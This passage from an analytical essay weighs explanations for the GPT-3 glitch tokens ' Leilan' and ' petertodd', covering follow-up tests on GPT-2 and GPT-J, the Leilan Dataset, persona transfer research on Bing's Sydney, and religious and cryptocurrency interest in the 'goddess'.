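The two tokens did have this kind of effect on the animal tales, but ordinary words do too. A story prompt containing "wedding" will probably produce a wedding, and one containing "goddess" will produce a goddess. To show that " Leilan" was pointing at a stored archetype, Watkins would have needed to find the goddess direction from other text, measure its cosine similarity with the token's embedding, and check whether the persona disappeared when he removed that component from the embedding. He could do none of this because OpenAI's interface accepted only text and returned only text and a few scores.

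### Random output, generously read

Some readers doubted there was anything to explain. One commenter on *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* proposed the null hypothesis that GPT-3 had barely trained on the token and was producing "basically random garbage", and compared interpreting the output to reading tarot cards. A fluent model can make nonsense sound meaningful, and people remember the striking outputs.

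Watkins's own work on GPT-J strengthens this objection. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), he picked arbitrary points in the embedding space, which correspond to no token, and had the model complete "A typical definition of" each one. At and near the centre of the embeddings, the answer was always "a person who is not a member of a group". Farther out, the definitions repeatedly involved royalty, religious groups, holes and small round things. A model can therefore produce recurring themes from an input that means nothing. Readers suggested that the themes came from the wording of the prompt, or from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the model. Either explanation would support the sceptic, because the themes would not come from the meaning of the input.

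This explanation could account for much of the consistency. It also fits the differences between models, since each would turn the same noise into its own kind of text. It explains the difference between tokens less well. The same prompts led to dark writing for " petertodd" and gentler writing for " Leilan", and both tones fit what is known of the names' histories online. Two meaningless embeddings could produce different tones by chance, but it would be a coincidence for both tones to match those histories.

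The direct test is to replace the token's embedding with random vectors and have people rate the outputs without knowing which embedding produced them. A commenter on the original post proposed using random vectors, and another pointed out that only OpenAI could do this with GPT-3. A third later recommended adding an untrained token to Llama 2 70B, a large model with public weights. That would show how often an untrained token produces a convincing character, but not what GPT-3 had learned about " Leilan".

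### An embedding for a contrast

Another commenter on the same post thought " petertodd" might stand for a difference between words. The suggestion is based on word2vec, an older method of learning embeddings, in which the vector for "king" plus the difference between "woman" and "man" is close to the vector for "queen". That difference is also a position in the embedding space, but no word corresponds to it.

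Suppose an embedding had just four entries, for noun, person, royal and female. "King" would be (1, 1, 1, 0) and "queen" would be (1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting "king" from "queen" leaves (0, 0, 0, 1), which represents only femaleness. If this vector appeared in a prompt, a model could not repeat it as a word, because no word has that position, but the femaleness could still affect everything the model wrote. The commenter guessed that " petertodd" was mostly "antagonist" minus "protagonist", with a little technology mixed in. The comment did not cover " Leilan", but the equivalent there might be "goddess" minus "god", or something nurturing minus something hostile.

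This proposal accounts for the failure to repeat the token, the steady tone across many kinds of text, and why the goddess's home differed between models. A contrast supplies a tone but no biographical details, so each model would have to generate its own.

The evidence for it is thin. The commenter gave davinci-instruct-beta some examples of words expressed as differences and asked for " petertodd" in the same form. At temperature 0 the model gave "antagonist" minus "protagonist", but also "dictator" minus "president" and "reference" minus "word". The form of the answer came from the examples, and the commenter agreed that the exercise proved nothing. In GPT-J, whose weights are public, Watkins found only innocuous tokens near " petertodd". Once he had excluded glitch tokens that lie close to everything, the nearest neighbour of " Leilan" was " Metatron", the name of one of her allies in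 the fan fiction. That looks more like an ordinary association between names than a pure contrast, although GPT-J and GPT-3 were trained on different text.

With GPT-3's embeddings, someone could have measured how strongly the embedding of " Leilan" aligned with directions such as "goddess" minus "god". They could also have given the model one of these difference vectors alone as input to see whether it described a moon goddess. Watkins asked OpenAI to release at least the embeddings if it could not keep the models running.

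### Ordinary associations

The simplest explanation is that GPT-3 learned a few ordinary facts about a rare name, from the game pages and perhaps from archaeology, and filled in the rest. The name also resembles the women's names Leila and Leilani. With little other information, a model asked about a female figure among gods would draw on the most common things people write about goddesses.

The sound of the name is the weakest part of this explanation, because GPT-3 received the name as a single token, not as letters. The letter probes show that GPT-J's embeddings contain information about spelling, so GPT-3 could have had some information about the resemblance, but the embedding of a token rarely seen in training would presumably contain less. The question hardly matters for the interviews, since the poem in the introduction calls Leilan "she".

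Sparse associations can explain both the shared goddess and the different details. All three models associated the name with gods, and their later training affected how they elaborated on it. A base model's answers would tend to vary more than those of a model trained as an assistant, which would usually settle on one standard answer. The motherhood theme is harder to explain this way, unless the word "archetype" in the prompt suggested it.

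Watkins hardly disputes the persona's sources, since his footnote lists the same ones, but he disagrees about what the token activated. He thinks GPT-3 had stored the Great Mother archetype as a unit, and " Leilan" activated it. On the simpler view, the token carried a weak version of the meaning of "goddess", and the model produced the persona from its general knowledge of goddesses. One could test this by giving the model a weakened embedding of the word "goddess". If the output resembled what " Leilan" produced, the stored archetype would not be needed to explain the persona.

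Another test would be to read every passage containing the token in GPT-3's training text, then train a model without those passages, but OpenAI has kept the text and the weights private. An easier test was possible until January 2024. " Skydragon" and " Tsukuyomi" come from the same game and were in the same vocabulary, so Watkins could have interviewed GPT-3 as each of them, using a neutral introduction. If GPT-3 had also portrayed them as wise and compassionate deities, the " Leilan" persona would not have needed a separate explanation.

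### Later research on persona directions

Later research has made one part of Watkins's hypothesis more plausible. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations under instructions to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and under instructions to avoid it. The difference gave a direction, and adding it to the activations of two open models made them show more of the trait. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues mapped directions for 275 characters in three larger open models, and found that the main line of variation ran from the usual assistant to roles very unlike it. Given these findings, a goddess direction in GPT-3 would not be surprising. But both teams measured activations deep inside modern models, and neither tested whether the input embedding of one rare token can line up with such a direction by accident.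 The second paper also supports the sceptics, because when Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the assistant, the output often became mystical and theatrical with no glitch token in the prompt.

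## Later tests, the public dataset and religious readings

GPT-2-small, GPT-2-xl and GPT-J, three smaller models with the same vocabulary as GPT-3, remained publicly available after OpenAI withdrew GPT-3. Watkins had thought such models too shallow to show the persona reliably, but he tested them and published the results in *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index dates the study to 23 December 2024. Watkins called it "a quick attempt" and gave no percentages like those he had published for GPT-3.

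### Three smaller models

Watkins gave each model three sentence openings. The first was "The archetype ' Leilan' represents", the second replaced " Leilan" with " petertodd", and the third named both archetypes and ended with "respectively". Each model completed each opening 250 times at temperature 1, for a total of 2,250 completions.

Leilan was usually feminine and spiritual in all three models. In GPT-2-xl she was a mother goddess and a source of life, in GPT-J a priestess, a shamaness or a queen mother, and in GPT-2-small more often a queen, a wife or a healer. But she could also be a king, a warrior or a dangerous enchantress. GPT-2-small associated her with the moon and water and " petertodd" with the sun and fire, although fire is Leilan's element in *Puzzle & Dragons*.

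All three models mentioned ancient Mesopotamia. This gives some support to the idea that archaeological writing about Tell Leilan shaped the token, an idea the GPT-3 figures had made seem doubtful. The word "archetype" can't fully explain the Mesopotamian references, because the same sentence with " petertodd" tended to produce modern and technical figures. Without counts, it is impossible to say whether Mesopotamia appeared in half the completions or in a handful.

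The " petertodd" in these models was much milder than the one davinci-instruct-beta's outputs had compared to Satan and Sauron. He was a patriarch in GPT-2-small, a stubborn everyman in GPT-2-xl and something like a project manager in GPT-J. He was only sometimes a villain. Watkins also prompted each model, 150 times per name, for a list of twenty English words associated with " petertodd" or " Leilan". The " petertodd" lists contained many more hostile and disturbing words than the " Leilan" lists, along with some words about Bitcoin. Watkins wrote that he did not know why.

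One likely reason is that the request for a word list doesn't mention archetypes. A sentence about what an archetype represents calls for a respectable abstract role, such as the ruler or the sage. If that wording made " petertodd" milder, it could also have made Leilan grander. Watkins doesn't report trying an invented name or another name from the game, so the size of this effect is unknown. Anyone could still measure it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, because their weights are public. They could also run the test with random embeddings, which outsiders couldn't do on GPT-3.

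### Chatbots as readers

Watkins had three chatbots, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, summarise the completions. He then gave all three sets of summaries back to each chatbot for a joint assessment. The joint assessments describe strong agreement, but the summaries don't support that description.

Summarising the GPT-2-small completions, Claude Opus described " petertodd" as the ruler, king and patriarch. Claude Sonnet instead associated kings and rulers with Leilan and described " petertodd" as disrupting the established order. GPT-4o wrote that the data mostly concerned Leilan and suggested only as a hypothesis that " petertodd" played an opposite role. Yet in its joint assessment, GPT-4o listed the opposition between the two names as a point of agreement among all three chatbots.

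The comparison between models is no more reliable. Two of the three summaries under GPT-2-small call the model GPT-2-xl, so either the chatbots got the name wrong or the data were mixed up. In the joint assessments, Claude Opus found the starkest contrasts in GPT-J, while Claude Sonnet found them in GPT-2-xl and described GPT-J's version of the relationship as the most fluid. Watkins's 2023 posts may also have influenced the chatbots' answers, since the posts were public and could have been in their training text.

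An appendix reports what the same chatbots said about Iain McGilchrist, a neuroscientist and literary scholar who writes about the brain's two hemispheres. All three likened " petertodd" to McGilchrist's left hemisphere and Leilan to the right. This is weak evidence for the parallel, because a chatbot will usually supply a connection when asked for one.

### What GPT-2 knew about the names

Another reason not to count the GPT-2 results as a repeat of the GPT-3 effect is that the names may have been more familiar to GPT-2. Martin Fell, a LessWrong commenter who has searched for glitch tokens in several models, found that GPT-2 recognized " petertodd" fairly well as "a crypto guy". He believed something similar was true of " Leilan", but was less sure.

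Fell's finding makes sense if OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same badly scraped pages that put the names into the vocabulary. That explanation would also fit some glitched GPT-2 output in *An examination of GPT-2′s boring yet effective glitch*, which the LessWrong user MiguelDev posted in April 2024. The output includes "The Seventh Angel Dragon Caller, Sonia", which reads like entries in a list of the game's characters. If Leilan appeared in GPT-2's training data mostly in such lists, the themes of motherhood and the moon may have come from the sentence about archetypes.

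### The nearest neighbour in GPT-J

GPT-J's embeddings can be used to study the token without a prompt. The closest token to " Leilan" was " Metatron", but only after Watkins had removed the glitch tokens.

He had to remove them because they would otherwise appear as the nearest neighbours of ordinary tokens they have nothing to do with. Rumbelow and Watkins had found that GPT-J's glitch tokens lie close to the centre of the embeddings, while the average token is at a distance of 1.00 from it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so two tokens at that distance in unrelated directions from the centre are about √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, apart, but each is only 1.00 from a token at the centre. If the angle between their directions is θ, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 cos θ), which is below 1.00 only when cos θ is above 0.5. An ordinary token's nearest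 neighbour will therefore be a glitch token unless another ordinary token is that closely aligned with it.

Metatron is an angel in Jewish tradition. The fan fiction in which Metatron fights beside Leilan presumably took its characters from *Puzzle & Dragons*, so the two names could also have appeared together in the game's menus. Either way, this favours the view that the model learned ordinary associations from a few pages. If the token had matched a stored Great Mother archetype, a neighbour such as " goddess", " mother" or " Ishtar" would be more likely.

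The result doesn't rule out the archetype. Names tend to lie near other names, so an embedding could have a goddess component and still be closest to an angel's name. Watkins also didn't give the distance, so " Metatron" may be the nearest ordinary token without being very near.

### The Leilan Dataset

The posts listed under Watkins's LessWrong username, mwatkins, include no new experiment on Leilan after the December 2024 study. His next large contribution was the Leilan Dataset, an archive he released into the public domain in 2026. It is larger than the data file into which he first organised the GPT-3 interviews in 2024.

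The 2026 release has 1,638 records: 600 GPT-3 transcripts and 1,038 responses from Anthropic's Claude models. The Claude responses contain 1,181 question-and-answer pairs. Watkins left out text from the base version of GPT-4.

The GPT-3 half helps readers check his account of the interviews. Many records include the model's name, the prompts and notes on how the software behaved. In some early transcripts, the interviewer, here called M, welcomes Leilan and introduces the poem about her thousand names as "heralding your emergence into our world". Readers could also count how often Leilan repeats a word that the interviewer has just used. But the archive's documentation describes no comparison interviews with an invented name in place of " Leilan".

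The Claude responses can't show what the token did, because Claude has a different tokenizer. " Leilan" is entry 50,216 in GPT-3's token list, but Claude probably receives the name as several ordinary pieces. Even if Claude's vocabulary did include " Leilan", the embedding would come from different training. When Claude writes as Leilan, it draws on the questions, any material supplied with them and whatever it has learned about goddesses, which may include Leilan herself because Watkins's posts had been online since 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the records are therefore evidence about Claude's ability to play a part, and readers who take the whole collection for the glitch token's output will be misled.

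### How Sydney reached later models

A persona can pass from one model to another through published text, even if the models don't share a token. People post a model's outputs and write about them, another company collects those pages for training, and the new model can then imitate the character.

Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, studied this route with a much more famous persona. Sydney was the character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, in the same weeks that Watkins was finding Leilan. Microsoft soon changed the chatbot so that users could no longer bring up Sydney, but by then her conversations had spread across blogs, social networks and newspapers.

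The two researchers had 12 models write children's stories about pairs of animals, many of them with a hidden message about AI. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, was either empty, the long original Bing prompt, or only "You are Sydney". With six topics and 21 pairs of animals, this came to 12 × 3 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 requests. Some models refused, including Claude 3 Opus, which turned down 59 of the 126 requests that used the Bing prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude but wrote the stories anyway.

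The three-word prompt is the most relevant to Leilan because it doesn't describe Sydney, so anything distinctive about the character has to come from the model's training. Milička and Bednářová note that the original Sydney repeated nearly identical short phrases, probably because of a fault in how Microsoft's software chose tokens. They found the same pattern in a story that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote as Sydney, in which a turtle and a hedgehog confess their fears in matching strings of short sentences. Newer models don't have the fault, so imitation is a reasonable explanation.

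However, this is only one example, and the paper doesn't measure how often the same model writes that way without a persona. The paper's main purpose was to build a collection for others to analyse. The collection includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are related to the models behind the original Sydney and could serve as a baseline if their training text predates her fame.

Nobody has shown a similar transfer for Leilan. To test for it, researchers could prompt a range of models trained before and after February 2023 with "You are Leilan", then do the same with several invented names. If only the newer models produced a moon goddess, and only for Leilan, the published texts would be the likely cause. Leilan is far less well known than Sydney, so the effect could easily be too small to find.

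The dataset makes such a transfer more likely, since one of its stated uses is training language models. It also complicates Watkins's hope that the interviews would help someone find the same archetype inside a bigger model. If that model was trained on the transcripts, a Leilan-like pattern inside it may just come from them. To test his idea, researchers would need a model trained without any text about her.

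### Devotees and a cryptocurrency

The journalist Ed Prideaux brought the story to readers interested in religion with *Glitchcraft*, an article published on 21 January 2025 in the newsletter *Ecstatic Integration*. He introduces Leilan as a nurturing goddess whom ChatGPT had "apparently spontaneously created", along with an evil wizard called petertodd.

The introduction wrongly names ChatGPT as the system, though the article later discusses GPT-3. ChatGPT did briefly write about Leilan as a goddess, but nearly all the evidence comes from the three GPT-3 models. The word "spontaneously" is also misleading, because every text was a response to a prompt, and the prompts for the long interviews already described the goddess.

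Some of the article's account of the two characters comes from neither system. Prideaux describes Leilan as a creative force linked to "the moon, water, emotions, and the subconscious", and " petertodd" as earthly, conservative and resistant to change. These descriptions closely follow Claude Opus's summary of what GPT-2-xl had written. Prideaux also presents the left and right hemispheres from the McGilchrist appendix as a tension in the AI's own understanding of reality.

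Prideaux adds that when someone asked a model to spell " petertodd", it produced the letters of "nothing is safe", and for " Leilan" it produced "everything is safe". The symmetry is striking but hard to weigh, because Prideaux doesn't say how many other spellings the model gave.

Watkins told Prideaux that a language model is like a crystal made from all human stories, which one can shine light through from endless angles. He answered the objection that Leilan is only a language model by asking, "But what's a real goddess?" He also suggested that people's interest was drawing her into "hyperstition", the philosopher Nick Land's term for a fiction that becomes real because people act on it.

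That reply changes the subject from GPT-3 to the people who read its output. Whether the token pointed to a stored archetype depends on the numbers inside the model. Hyperstition requires only an audience, so it could happen even if every line about Leilan began as noise. A following would therefore be no evidence that the archetype was ever in the model.

It is unclear how large a following the religion has. Prideaux writes that it is attracting devotees and mentions a possible HBO documentary. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (February 2025) repeats the claim about devotees, but it only summarizes his article and gives no names or numbers. It also attributes the whole affair to ChatGPT and treats text-davinci-003 as "another version" of it.

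According to Religion Watch, Leilan had attracted speculators by late 2024, and someone had created a cryptocurrency token with that name, unrelated to the tokens that language models process. Religion Watch doesn't report who issued it or how much of it was traded. The coin is evidence that someone hoped to sell the name, but not that anyone worshipped Leilan.

The notice also quotes Beth Singler of the University of Zurich, who thinks AI spirituality could spread because it offers direct experience, without a priest, through prompts that anyone can repeat. Leilan fits this poorly because nobody outside OpenAI has been able to repeat the prompts that made her known since January 2024. Newcomers have to rely on the texts Watkins saved or ask another model to play her.

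In a comment on *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality*, a reader who signs himself Alejandro and describes himself as Aymara said he had loaded "the leilan json file" and several articles into NotebookLM, a Google tool that can turn documents into a podcast. He connected petertodd and Leilan with *yanantin*, an Andean idea of opposites that belong together, and wondered whether other glitch tokens might fill out a pantheon. He was interested in people "creating our own gods", though nothing in the comment suggests that he prays to Leilan. He also thought that the training of most models was biased towards Western sources.

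By 2026 AI religion had become a wider subject, and its best-known figures did not come from glitch tokens. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed faith attributed to AI agents on Moltbook, a social network that opened to them in January. *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) discusses a *Harper's* report by Sam Kestenbaum on Americans who use ChatGPT to summon spirits. Kestenbaum lists spirits called Nova, Solchi, Verya and Avalon, but not Leilan. Most of his subjects don't believe the machine is alive. They think the spirits were always there and that the chatbot works like a faster Ouija board. One man in Mississippi says he heard from Verya for years before ChatGPT existed.
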